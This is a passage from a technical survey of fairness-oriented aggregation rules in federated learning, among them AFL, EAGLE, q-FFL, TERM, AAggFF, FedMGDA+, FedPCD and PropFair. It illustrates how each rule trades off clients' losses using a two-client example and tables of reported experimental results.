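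Grouping also weakens the protection for individuals. Ro and colleagues prove that no client's true loss exceeds the largest true group loss, but the proof assumes that each client's data distribution is a mixture of the groups' distributions. An Argentinian who types very differently from other Argentinians could have a much higher loss.

### Allowing for small samples in the worst case

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, keep individual clients and treat both the mixture and each client's own distribution as uncertain. For client i, they consider every distribution within a Wasserstein distance εᵢ of the client's sample. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their method, BiDRO-FedAvg, approximately minimises the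 worst expected loss over all these distributions and all mixtures of clients.

If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most K, client i's worst expected loss is at most its observed loss plus an allowance of Kεᵢ. A client with less data needs a larger εᵢ to cover its true distribution with the same confidence, so its allowance is larger. Suppose a large client has an observed loss of 0.50 and an allowance of 0.02, while a small one has 0.45 and 0.20. The totals are 0.52 and 0.65, so training concentrates on the small client.

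The skewness penalty does the opposite, moving weight away from small clients. Both are reasonable responses to different risks. The penalty guards against a few unlucky examples damaging the model for everyone, while the allowance covers the case where a small client only appears well served because its few examples happened to be easy.

The allowance can make the model very cautious when there are many clients with different needs. Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that their set of distributions contains the true one. If each of 100 clients has a 99 per cent chance of being covered, the chance that all are covered may be only 37 per cent, so a strong overall guarantee needs larger distances. When clients are similar, and so conflict little, one client's set can cover the others too, which makes the guarantee much stronger.

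Unlike AFL, BiDRO-FedAvg allows several local steps and doesn't need every client in every round. But Liu and colleagues tested it only in a simulation of market demand, so it lacks the kind of real-device evidence that came from the Spanish keyboards.

### Equal losses or equal sacrifices

So far, the client with the highest loss has counted as the worst-off. The emoji example shows why this is controversial. At the maximin solution, p = 0.5, both clients have a loss of 0.693. That is the lowest loss B could have under any model, but A could have had a loss of zero. The compromise therefore raises only A's loss above its minimum, and it does so because B's labels are noisier.

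The alternative is to compare loss gaps, which measure each client's loss from its floor, the lowest loss it could reach with its own model. Setting the two gaps equal gives

−ln p = −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p) − ln 2,

which simplifies to (1 − p)/p = 1/4, so p = 0.8. Each client then has a gap of 0.223. Any other p would make one of the gaps larger, so this is also the maximin choice when we measure by gaps.

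| p | A's loss | B's loss | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The utilitarian choice with equal weights is p = 0.75. At that point, B has the higher loss but A has the larger gap, so the two versions of maximin change the model in opposite directions.

The same thing happens in real data. Mohri and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, so we can estimate the gap between how well the shared model and a group's own model perform for that group. In the text experiment, pooled training gives documents a gap of 0.144 and film dialogue a gap of 0.024. AFL reduces the gap for documents to 0.028 but raises the gap for dialogue to 0.252, so by this measure the worst-off group does worse under AFL than under pooled training. AFL does better in the census data.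 Pooled training puts people with doctorates 4.0 percentage points below the accuracy of their own model and everyone else only 0.1 points below theirs, while AFL puts both groups about 2.1 points below.

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, argue that a fair model should have similar loss gaps for all clients. They point out that a model with equal loss for every client can't do better than the lowest loss achievable on the hardest client's data. Clients with easy data may then have to accept a worse model without helping anyone.

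Erraji and colleagues credit Chu and colleagues, who introduced FOCUS in 2023, as the first to question comparisons of raw losses. They describe FOCUS as a method that groups clients into clusters, builds a model for each cluster, and measures each client's gap relative to its cluster's model. This removes some of the conflict because clients with different needs no longer have to share a model. In the emoji example, A and B could each have their own p and a gap of zero. FOCUS doesn't help when everyone has to use one model. Erraji and colleagues also say its theoretical guarantees depend on very strong assumptions about the data.

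### EAGLE and levelling down

Erraji and colleagues designed an algorithm, EAGLE, for a single shared model. It minimises the average loss plus a penalty on differences between clients' gaps. In each round, client k measures its gap rₖ and sends it to the server. The server then calculates the client's weight for the next round,

wₖ = 1 + 4ρ(rₖ − the average gap of the other clients),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The client multiplies its gradients by this weight during local training.

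A client's weight can be negative. With ρ = 1, this happens when its gap is more than 0.25 below the average of the others. The client's local steps then raise its own loss. This can narrow the differences between clients without helping anyone, which critics of strict equality call levelling down. Erraji and colleagues rescale the weights to keep training stable but preserve their signs.

One of their experiments used DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous images. They divided 8,000 images among five clients, and the proportion of each client's images that were ambiguous ranged from none to all. A negative gap means the shared model did better than the client's own model on that client's validation data (examples held back from training).

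| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy (%) | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 88.9 | 0.081 |
| AFL | −0.016 | −0.822 | 88.2 | 0.083 |
| EAGLE, ρ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 89.7 | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, ρ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 84.3 | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, ρ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 81.8 | 0.005 |

EAGLE with ρ = 0.3 did best for the client with the largest gap, but its gaps were slightly less equal than FedAvg's, so greater equality can't explain the improvement. With ρ = 3, the gaps were nearly equal, but even the smallest exceeded FedAvg's largest, so every client would have been better off with FedAvg. Minimising the largest gap would avoid this result, because making a well-served client worse off doesn't reduce the largest gap.

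On a very uneven split of the EMNIST handwriting data, the largest gap among ten clients was 0.106 with FedAvg, 0.152 with AFL and 0.073 with EAGLE at ρ = 1. This is the expected order, but the reported uncertainties, between 0.12 and 0.21, are larger than the differences between methods. With ρ = 5, EAGLE's largest gap rose to 0.203 and its accuracy was about four points below FedAvg's.

EAGLE also needs every client to stay available throughout training, which suits hospitals better than phones.

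### The floor has to be estimated

A loss gap is only as accurate as the estimate of the client's floor. In principle, the floor is the lowest loss that any available model could reach on the client's true data distribution, so no shared model can have a lower loss. In the DirtyMNIST experiment, however, FedAvg's loss was below every client's estimated floor, by as much as 0.877. Sampling noise in the validation data may explain a little of this, but most of the estimates were probably too high because the clients had too little data to train a good model alone.

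The same problem occurred on a larger scale with the Spanish keyboards. The model trained only on Argentinian phones had a perplexity of 55.0 for Argentina, while AgnosticFedAvg, which also used other countries' data, reached 53.4. Even data from a whole country's phones didn't provide a reliable floor in that training run.

These errors can make clients with little data look better served than they are. Suppose a large and a small hospital both have a true floor of 0.30. The large one trains its own model to a loss of 0.32, while the small one reaches only 0.60. If the shared model has a loss of 0.50 at the large hospital and 0.60 at the small one, the measured gaps are 0.18 and 0. EAGLE would give more weight to the large hospital, although the small one's true gap is larger, at 0.30 compared with 0.20.

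Using training loss instead would often cause the opposite error. A flexible model can memorise a small dataset and reach a loss near zero, which makes the floor look very low and the gap very large. Erraji and colleagues avoid this by estimating floors on validation data, and list the need for reliable estimates as a limitation of their method.

AFL has the advantage of not needing this estimate, because it compares raw losses. But comparing raw losses treats every client's floor as zero, which in the emoji example is correct for A and wrong by 0.693 for B. Subtracting even a rough estimate of the floor would probably be better when clients have plenty of data and very different noise levels, but the estimated gaps may be less reliable than the raw losses when each client has only a few examples.

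### Noise and disadvantage

Even a perfectly measured floor leaves a moral question open, because how a client should be treated may depend on why its data is noisy. Carey and Wu describe a network of hospitals that train a brain-tumour classifier together. In one case, hospital A has poor scans because it received less funding. In another, it had the same funding as the others but chose to spend less on scanning. They suggest aiming for similar performance at every hospital in the first case, and for better performance at the other hospitals in the second.

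The data could be identical in both cases. Loss gap parity would accept hospital A's high loss as normal either way, which seems wrong if the network is responsible for the poor equipment. Maximin on raw losses would favour hospital A either way, and would also favour it if its loss were high only because its patients' tumours were harder to classify.

Carey and Wu respond by letting the people running the system choose among four principles in a single framework, UDJ-FL. Each hospital first trains alone for a few rounds and calculates vᵢ, the average entropy of its model's predictions. Entropy is zero when a model is certain and ln 2 when it is evenly split between two labels, so they use vᵢ as an estimate of the noise in the hospital's data. Three of the principles then correspond to these sums:

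| Principle | What the server minimises |
|---|---|
| Rawlsian | Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ^(1+β), with β above 0 |
| Egalitarian | Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ |
| Utilitarian | Σᵢ fᵢ/vᵢ |

The fourth principle, desert, aims to give better results to clients with cleaner data.

Suppose that client A in the emoji example accepts the emoji 99 per cent of the time instead of always. Its entropy is then 0.056, compared with 0.693 for B. The Rawlsian sum gives p = 0.5 when β is very large, the egalitarian sum gives 0.54, and the utilitarian sum gives 0.95, so the choice of sum can move p across most of the range between the two clients' ideal points. Calling the last sum "utilitarian" is unusual, because it gives B about a twelfth of A's weight, and equal weights would give a lower average loss.

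Carey and Wu report that UDJ-FL matched or beat other methods on their measures of fairness, but their Rawlsian measure is a weak test. It is the change in accuracy relative to FedAvg for the client with the noisiest data, minus the average change for the other clients. If the noisiest client loses one point and every other client loses five, the score is +4, even though accuracy has fallen for every client.

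The noise estimate has a problem similar to that of the estimated floor. A model that has memorised a small dataset may be very confident, so a hospital with few patients can appear to have clean data and therefore get less weight under the Rawlsian and egalitarian sums.

Carey and Wu also classify FOCUS as a desert-based method, while Erraji and colleagues treat it as a forerunner of loss gap parity. Both descriptions fit, because when every client's loss exceeds its floor by the same amount, clients with cleaner data end up with lower losses. Whether that counts as equal treatment or as a reward depends partly on why their data is cleaner, which the server can't learn from the losses.

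A network that wants to compensate an underfunded hospital therefore needs information about funding and must decide how much compensation the shared model should provide. In the emoji example, moving from equal gaps at p = 0.8 to maximin at p = 0.5 lowers B's loss by 0.223 and raises A's by 0.470. B's loss is then as low as any model can make it. For an underfunded hospital, better scanners could lower that minimum.

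## q-FFL and tilted losses: between the average and the worst case

FedAvg minimises a weighted average of the clients' losses, while agnostic federated learning (AFL) minimises only the highest one. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) proposed a rule in between, q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), which gives clients with high losses extra weight without ignoring the others. They considered AFL too rigid and noted that nobody had tested it with more than three clients.

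### Raising each loss to a power

q-FFL minimises

Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ(θ)^(q+1) / (q + 1),

where pᵢ is client i's nominal weight, usually its share of the examples, and q is a number the server chooses, zero or higher. The gradient of this sum is Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ^q∇fᵢ, so q-FFL multiplies each client's nominal weight by fᵢ^q. If one client has twice the loss of another with the same nominal weight, it gets twice the weight when q is 1 and 32 times the weight when q is 5. Setting q = 0 gives FedAvg's objective, and as q grows the rule approaches AFL's.

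In the emoji example, suppose that A, who always accepts the emoji, and B, who accepts it half the time, have equal nominal weights. Writing p without a subscript for the model's probability, the gradient is zero when

(f_A/f_B)^q = (2p − 1) / (2(1 − p)).

For q = 0 this gives p = 0.75, as before. For other values we have to solve it numerically.

| q | p | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss | A's share of the weight |
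|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.397 | 0.756 | 0.577 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.451 | 0.732 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.526 | 0.710 | 0.618 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.576 | 0.701 | 0.639 | 12% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0% |

Moving from q = 0 to q = 1 raises A's loss by about 1.4 units for each unit it takes off B's. Moving from q = 5 to q = 10 raises A's loss by about 5.5 units for each unit it takes off B's. If maximin would raise A's loss too much, the server can therefore use a smaller q and still get much of the benefit for B.

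### One step size for every q

The right step size for gradient descent depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. If the gradient of fᵢ changes at a rate of at most L, Li and colleagues show that the gradient of fᵢ^(q+1)/(q + 1) changes at a rate of at most

Lfᵢ^q + qfᵢ^(q−1)‖∇fᵢ‖².

This bound can vary widely with a client's loss. If q is 5, L is 1 and the gradient has length 1, the bound is 112 for a client with a loss of 2 and 0.34 for one with a loss of 0.5. A fixed step size could therefore be far too large early in training and far too small later, and the server would have to tune it again for every q.

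Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, estimates the step size instead. The server tunes the step size once, with q = 0, and sets L to its inverse.

1. The server picks clients at random, with probabilities pᵢ, and sends them the model θ.
2. Client i trains as in FedAvg and reaches θᵢ. It treats gᵢ = L(θ − θᵢ) as its gradient.
3. It sends back fᵢ^q gᵢ and a number hᵢ, which is the bound above with gᵢ in place of ∇fᵢ.
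4. The server subtracts Σᵢ fᵢ^q gᵢ / Σᵢ hᵢ from θ.

With q = 0, every hᵢ equals L, and the new model is the plain average of the returned models.

Replacing the gradient with the result of several local steps is a heuristic, and it doesn't remove client drift. In most experiments, q-FedAvg converged in fewer rounds than a version in which each client sent a single gradient. It was slower on a synthetic dataset with very different clients, and Li and colleagues suggest drift may be the reason.

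### The original results

Li and colleagues define a fairer model as one whose test accuracy is more uniform across clients, and measure this mainly by variance. They don't aim for identical accuracy across clients, and they want average accuracy to stay about the same. The table compares q = 0 with a tuned q on four datasets. Results are averaged over five random divisions of the data, and accuracies are percentages.

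| Dataset and tuned q | Average | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, q = 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors, q = 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Tweet sentiment, q = 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare, q = 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

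The variance fell by 45 per cent on average. The vehicle-sensor result is the most impressive, because the worst tenth of clients gained 27 points, the best tenth lost less than 2, and the average hardly changed. On the synthetic data, the worst tenth gained 12 points, but the average fell by 1.8.

The Shakespeare result is much less convincing. With q = 0.001, a client with twice the loss of another gets only 0.07 per cent more weight, which is too little to explain a one-third fall in variance. The fall could be due to chance, since the reported uncertainties are 41 and 27, or to the shorter steps q-FedAvg takes when q is above zero.

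Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with sampling all clients equally often. Equal sampling tended to give more uniform accuracy on the training data, but q-FFL tended to on the test data. They suggest that equal sampling overfits clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

On the census and clothing data from the original AFL experiments, q-FFL was more accurate than AFL for the worst-off group. Accuracy for people with doctorates was 69.9 per cent with q = 0, 73.0 with AFL and 74.4 with the largest q tested. For shirts it was 66.0, 71.4 and 74.7. The largest q reduced average accuracy by 0.9 points on the census data and 1.7 on the clothing data. AFL minimises the highest training loss directly, so these results don't show that q-FFL has a better objective for the worst-off. AFL may just be harder to train, since its shirt accuracy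 varied much more between runs and AFL took more rounds to reach similar results.

### Tilted losses

The four researchers behind q-FFL proposed a second rule a year later. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with a tilted loss. Applied to clients, their method (TERM) minimises

(1/t) ln Σᵢ pᵢe^(tfᵢ),

where t is the tilt. Each client's weight is proportional to pᵢe^(tfᵢ). As t approaches zero the objective becomes the ordinary weighted average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss. For a class of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising t from zero never increases the highest loss or the variance of the losses, and never reduces the average loss.

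For t = 2 we can solve the emoji example by hand. The difference f_A − f_B is ½ ln((1 − p)/p), so with equal nominal weights the ratio of A's weight to B's is (1 − p)/p. Setting this equal to (2p − 1)/(2(1 − p)) gives p = 2/3, which is close to the answer for q-FFL with q = 1.

Li and colleagues tested TERM on data held in one place. In one test, they compressed credit records for people with high and low levels of education and measured each group's loss gap, which is its error relative to the best compression for that group alone. The two groups' gaps were almost identical with t = 200. With t = 10, they still differed, but by less than under ordinary training.

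A negative t reduces the weight of clients with a high loss. In another test, 100 simulated people labelled images, 20 of them always correctly and 80 at random. With t = −2 applied to each person's total loss, TERM was as accurate as a model trained without the 80 random labellers. But a client with unusual needs can also have a high loss, and the same setting would make the model worse for that client. The server can't determine from the loss alone whether to use a positive or a negative tilt.

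One partial solution is to tilt at two levels. Li and colleagues combined a negative tilt for individual examples with a positive tilt for classes. They tested this on HIV data in which one class was twenty times rarer than the other and 30 per cent of the examples had shuffled labels. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24 to 78 per cent, and overall accuracy from 83 to 90 per cent. A federated server could similarly discount odd examples within each client and favour clients with high losses. This should work best when the bad labels are random, because Li and colleagues found that TERM can fit large errors that follow a pattern.

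### A family of means

Zhang and colleagues show that FedAvg, q-FFL and TERM all minimise a generalised mean of the losses,

φ⁻¹(Σᵢ pᵢφ(fᵢ)),

where φ is an increasing function and φ⁻¹ reverses it. FedAvg uses φ(f) = f, q-FFL uses f^(q+1), and TERM uses e^(tf). At p = 0.75 in the emoji example, the losses are 0.288 and 0.837. Their ordinary mean is 0.562, the q-FFL mean is 0.626 for q = 1 and 0.786 for q = 10, and the maximum is 0.837.

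At the best model, the gradient of this mean is zero, which requires

Σᵢ λᵢ∇fᵢ = 0, with λᵢ proportional to pᵢφ′(fᵢ).

The same condition holds at the minimum of an ordinary weighted sum with weights λᵢ. So if the losses are convex, FedAvg's objective with fixed weights of 34 per cent for A and 66 per cent for B would give the same model as q-FFL with q = 1. q-FFL's advantage is that the server doesn't need to know these weights in advance.

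q-FFL keeps the factor pᵢ in each client's weight. Suppose A has 90 per cent of the examples. For B to get as much weight as A, its loss must be 9^(1/q) times A's, which is 9 times for q = 1, 3 times for q = 2 and 1.25 times for q = 10. With q = 1 the model settles at p = 0.82, compared with 0.67 if the clients have equal nominal weights, and 0.95 under FedAvg. Reaching p = 0.75 requires a q of about 2.1, but the server could get the same result with q = 0 by giving the clients equal nominal weights.

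Raising q therefore offsets the advantage of large clients only when small clients have higher losses. If both have the same loss, the large client keeps nine times the weight at every finite q. Zhang and colleagues also write TERM as a game like AFL's, in which an adversary chooses the weights λᵢ but incurs a penalty of (1/t) Σᵢ λᵢ ln(λᵢ/pᵢ) for moving them away from the data shares pᵢ. A higher t lowers the penalty, but it is still measured from the data shares.

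Some software leaves out the size factor. Li and colleagues' algorithm accounts for size by sampling larger clients more often, and the server then adds up their updates without further weighting. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.qfedavg* (2025), part of an open-source federated learning library, uses the same sum but includes every connected client by default. Its documentation describes q = 0 as equivalent to FedAvg, but at that setting the code averages the clients' models equally instead of weighting them by size.

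### Losses, utilities and the meaning of q

Li and colleagues took the idea for q-FFL from α-fairness, a rule for sharing resources such as bandwidth among the users of a network. It maximises

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where uᵢ is user i's utility, and uses Σᵢ pᵢ ln uᵢ when α = 1. Setting α = 0 gives the utilitarian sum, α = 1 gives a weighted Nash product, and a very large α gives maximin. Zhang and colleagues describe q-FFL as only an analogy, because it sets α = −q, puts losses in place of utilities and minimises the result. No q of zero or more gives the Nash product of those utilities.

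We can make the correspondence exact by choosing a utility function, but the value of α depends on which one we choose. If a client's utility is 1/f, FedAvg is α-fairness with α = 2, and q-FFL has α = q + 2. If utility is a constant minus the loss, FedAvg has α = 0. If utility is e^(−f), which for cross-entropy is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers, FedAvg has α = 1 and TERM has α = 1 + t. So q or t alone doesn't determine how strongly a server favours badly served clients.

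The effect of q also depends on where zero is on the loss scale. Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change the q-FFL solution, because all the weights change by the same factor, but adding the same number to every loss does. If we add 1 to both losses in the emoji example, q = 1 gives p = 0.71 instead of 0.67, and q has to rise to about 2.8 to bring p back to 0.67. TERM's solution doesn't change when we add the same number to every loss, but it does change when we multiply every loss by the same number. With t = 2, for example, calculating the losses with base-2 instead of natural logarithms moves p from 0.67 to 0.65.

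Subtracting a different number from each client's loss changes both rules. If q-FFL uses loss gaps instead of losses in the emoji example, q = 1 gives p = 0.78. Increasing q from zero then helps A instead of B, because A has the larger gap at p = 0.75.

A server can choose q by training models with several values in parallel and comparing them on validation data, as Li and colleagues suggest. They report further improvements from letting each client pick the model that works best for it. This avoids part of the conflict, since A could use a model with a low q and B one with a high q. Ditto, a method described in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?* (2023), goes further by having every client keep its own model close to the shared one. Ditto produced fairer results than TERM, but each client has to store and train its extra model throughout.

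### Weights that remember earlier rounds

Hahn, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making*, treat the choice of weights as a decision that the server makes again in every round. They show that FedAvg, q-FFL and TERM all follow the update

new weightᵢ ∝ old weightᵢ × e^(rᵢ/η),

where rᵢ is the server's response to client i's loss and η controls how strongly the server reacts. For q-FFL, rᵢ is q ln fᵢ and η is 1. For TERM, rᵢ is fᵢ and η is 1/t. In both cases the "old weight" is always the client's data share, so the server starts again from the data shares in every round.

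Hahn and colleagues consider this a flaw, since each round gives the server little information. If K clients with N examples each take part, the model update uses KN examples, but the update to the client weights uses only K losses. Their method, AAggFF, uses the losses from all earlier rounds. It adapts algorithms for repeatedly dividing money among assets, with clients in place of assets and losses in place of returns. One version is for consortia, and another is for networks of phones, where most clients miss any given round.

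Carrying client weights over from earlier rounds can change the welfare rule as well as reduce noise. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and one's loss stays 0.4 above the other's for ten rounds. TERM with t = 1 gives the client with the higher loss 1.5 times the weight in every round. If the same update started from the previous round's weights, the ratio would reach 55 by the tenth round. A persistent disadvantage would then push the weights towards maximin, as in AFL's original algorithm, which also carries weights forward. AAggFF uses a different formula, but Hahn and colleagues also describe its overall objective as an approximation of the worst-case one.

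Hahn and colleagues prove that the server's regret, the total penalty on its choices minus the total penalty for the best fixed weights in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The method itself defines this penalty, so the proof can't establish that the worst-off clients get a good model. They report that in their experiments AAggFF improved results for these clients while maintaining overall performance.

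### Penalising variance directly

If the aim is uniform results, a server could add the variance of the losses to its objective. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, study an objective of this kind,

F + (λ/2n) Σᵢ(fᵢ − F)²,

where F is the average loss of the n clients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They show that it is closely related to q-FFL. With q = 1 and equal weights, q-FFL minimises half the average squared loss, which equals half of F² plus half the variance.

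But lowering one client's loss while the others stay the same always improves the q-FFL and TERM objectives, whereas it can worsen the variance-penalized objective. Under the variance penalty, a client's weight is proportional to 1 + λ(fᵢ − F), which is negative if its loss is more than 1/λ below the average. The penalty can therefore lead to levelling down, as with EAGLE.

Kharaghani and colleagues also propose a penalty on differences between the clients' gradients. This favours models that each client's training would change in a similar way, whatever the client's loss. They compared both penalties with earlier methods on four image datasets, divided among 50 or 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. They tuned every method on validation data and ran each comparison with five random seeds. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, followed by the variance across clients,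 for two datasets with 100 clients each. The results are for the exact version of each penalty, which needs an extra exchange with the server in each round.

| Method | CIFAR-100, very uneven | CIFAR-100, less uneven | Tiny ImageNet, very uneven | Tiny ImageNet, less uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, equal weights | 67.0 / 0.88 | 66.4 / 0.92 | 59.0 / 0.47 | 59.4 / 0.44 |
| q-FFL | 66.4 / 0.90 | 67.2 / 0.92 | 58.8 / 0.56 | 59.7 / 0.47 |
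| AAggFF | 66.8 / 0.93 | 67.2 / 0.89 | 59.2 / 0.51 | 59.7 / 0.49 |
| AFL | 57.5 / 4.94 | 67.5 / 2.49 | 59.3 / 3.67 | 55.2 / 1.69 |
| Loss penalty | 67.2 / 0.88 | 67.3 / 0.82 | 59.2 / 0.49 | 59.6 / 0.46 |
| Gradient penalty | 69.2 / 0.79 | 69.7 / 0.78 | 59.9 / 0.47 | 62.8 / 0.36 |

q-FFL's accuracy was within a point of FedAvg's in all four columns, and it never had a lower variance. This is a long way from the 45 per cent reduction in the 2019 experiments. One possible reason is that the tuning could choose a q as low as 0.0001, which would make q-FFL almost identical to FedAvg. Image labels also create little conflict between clients. AAggFF did no better than q-FFL overall, and AFL had by far the highest variance in every column.

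The gradient penalty raised average accuracy by between 0.9 and 3.4 points and reduced the variance in three of the four columns. Since the average rose too, some of the gain probably came from better training rather than a different balance between the clients. Kharaghani and colleagues report only averages and variances, so we can't tell how much the worst-off clients gained under any of these methods. In the 2019 experiments, the worst tenth of clients gained between 2 and 27 points, while the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.4.

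## FedMGDA+, PropFair and CoreFed: rules taken from bargaining

FedAvg, q-FFL and AFL can all make one client worse off to help another. In a negotiation, someone who would lose from a change can refuse it. Some aggregation rules protect clients in a similar way, and how much this protection helps each client depends on what that client would have without an agreement.

### Moving only when every client gains

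FedMGDA+, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts an older method for problems with several objectives, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). In each round, the server looks for a change that lowers every client's loss. Let gᵢ be the gradient of client i's loss. The server chooses weights λᵢ, which are not negative and add up to 1, to make the combined gradient

g = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ

as short as possible. It then moves the model a small distance against g.

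This protects every client because gᵢ·g is at least ‖g‖² for all of them. If it were smaller for some client, shifting a little weight to that client would make g shorter, but g is already the shortest combination. A small step of size η therefore lowers each client's loss by at least about η‖g‖². When g is zero, no small change lowers every loss at once, and the server stops. Rao, Li and colleagues (2025) call such a model Pareto critical in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*.

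In the emoji example, where A always accepts the emoji and B accepts it half the time, each gradient is just a slope.

| p | Slope of A's loss | Slope of B's loss | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3.33 | −0.95 | Raise p |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | 4.44 | Stop |

If training starts at 0.3, both clients gain as p rises to 0.5, and training stops there because a higher p would hurt B. If training starts at 0.9, the slopes have opposite signs, and weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B cancel them exactly, so the server stops at once. Both clients have a loss of 0.693 in the first case, while in the second A's loss is 0.105 and B's is 1.204. Both models are Pareto optimal, and only the starting point determines which client does well. As Rao and colleagues point out, reaching the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto optimal outcomes) does not guarantee fairness.

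Starting from a bad model doesn't make the outcome neutral either, since every starting point below 0.5 leads to B's ideal model. MGDA tends to give the most weight to the client with the shortest gradient, and a client's gradient shrinks as the model approaches that client's optimum. A client already near its optimum can therefore delay changes that would help others much more.

### Bargaining over each round's update

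Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Local Relational Augmentation and Global Nash Equilibrium for Federated Learning*, use the Nash product to choose each round's change. If client i sends back the update Δᵢ, the server picks the change Δ, up to a fixed length, that maximises

Σᵢ ln(Δᵢ·Δ).

The product Δᵢ·Δ measures how far the change moves the model in the direction of client i's update. The fallback is to leave the model unchanged, which gives every client zero. Despite the title, this is a bargaining problem, not a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses its own best response to the others.

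Suppose two clients send updates at right angles to each other, with lengths 1 and 3. Averaging them equally moves the model three times as far in the second client's direction as in the first's. MGDA does the reverse, and the Nash product moves the model equally far in both directions. If the second update were longer only because that client measured its loss in smaller units, only the Nash direction would be unaffected by that choice of units.

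Liao and colleagues also tested their system with size-weighted averaging in place of the bargaining step. On the most uneven division of CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, bargaining raised the shared model's accuracy from 38.6 to 50.6 per cent. On a less uneven division, accuracy rose only from 73.6 to 74.1 per cent. The comparison is useful because only the aggregation changed, but it doesn't show how the worst-off client fared. The result also still depends on the starting point. At p = 0.9 in the emoji example, no change benefits both clients, so the model stays where it is.

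### Putting the average first

MGDA treats all clients alike, even when the average of their updates would already help everyone. Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, give priority to the average and change it only as much as necessary to protect individual clients. The server scales the FedAvg update and the clients' updates to length 1, calls them a and aᵢ, and finds the direction d that solves

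minimise ½‖d − a‖², subject to aᵢ·d ≥ τ for every client i.

The number τ is the minimum progress each client must make. If the direction a already meets every requirement, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the server takes the direction closest to a that does and rescales it to the length of the FedAvg update.

Suppose client A has 90 per cent of the data and its update points along (1, 0), while client B's update points along (−0.6, 0.8). The table gives each client's progress per unit of movement.

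| Rule | A's progress | B's progress |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.00 | −0.52 |
| MGDA | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| FedPCD, τ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

FedPCD favours A once B has received its minimum, because it gives priority to the average, which A dominates, although it doesn't explicitly rank one client above another.

The method has no solution when clients' requirements are exactly opposed. At p = 0.9, for example, A needs p to rise and B needs it to fall. In their convergence proof, Irshaid and colleagues assume that a suitable direction always exists, with a fixed margin, and conclude that every client's gradient shrinks to zero. That can only happen if some model is a stationary point for every client at once, and they acknowledge that such a model may not exist when clients have different objectives.

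The FedPCD experiments used three image datasets divided among 100 clients by label, which creates little lasting conflict of this kind. With 5 per cent of clients taking part in each round and the most uneven division of CIFAR-10, FedPCD reached an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent, and 52.9 per cent for the worst tenth of clients. FedAvg reached 48.1 and 18.7 per cent, and FedMGDA+ reached 39.4 and 16.1 per cent. FedPCD had the highest average in all 18 combinations of dataset, division and participation, though each of its results was the best from six values of τ.

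Some of FedPCD's gain may come from storing old updates. It keeps the latest update from every client that took part in the previous ten rounds and protects those clients too, so with five clients per round it protects about 43 clients instead of 5. Two of its stronger competitors, FedFV and FedLF, also store old updates.

### Proportional fairness

PropFair, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, chooses among Pareto optimal models instead of stopping at the first one. It maximises

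Σᵢ pᵢ ln(M − fᵢ(θ)),

where pᵢ is again client i's nominal weight and M is a constant that should be larger than any client's loss. Client i's utility is uᵢ = M − fᵢ. A small change in uᵢ changes its logarithm by the size of the change divided by uᵢ, so the rule counts relative gains. If two clients have equal weights, a change that raises one's utility by 2 per cent and lowers the other's by 1 per cent is an improvement.

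We can turn this into a condition on the final model in three steps. Let θ* be the best model, with utilities uᵢ*, and let θ be any other model, with utilities uᵢ.

1. If the losses are convex, a model a fraction t of the way from θ* to θ gives client i a utility of at least uᵢ* + t(uᵢ − uᵢ*).
2. For small t, moving there raises the weighted sum of logarithms by at least about t Σᵢ pᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ*)/uᵢ*.
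3. Since θ* already maximises that sum, the move cannot raise it. Therefore

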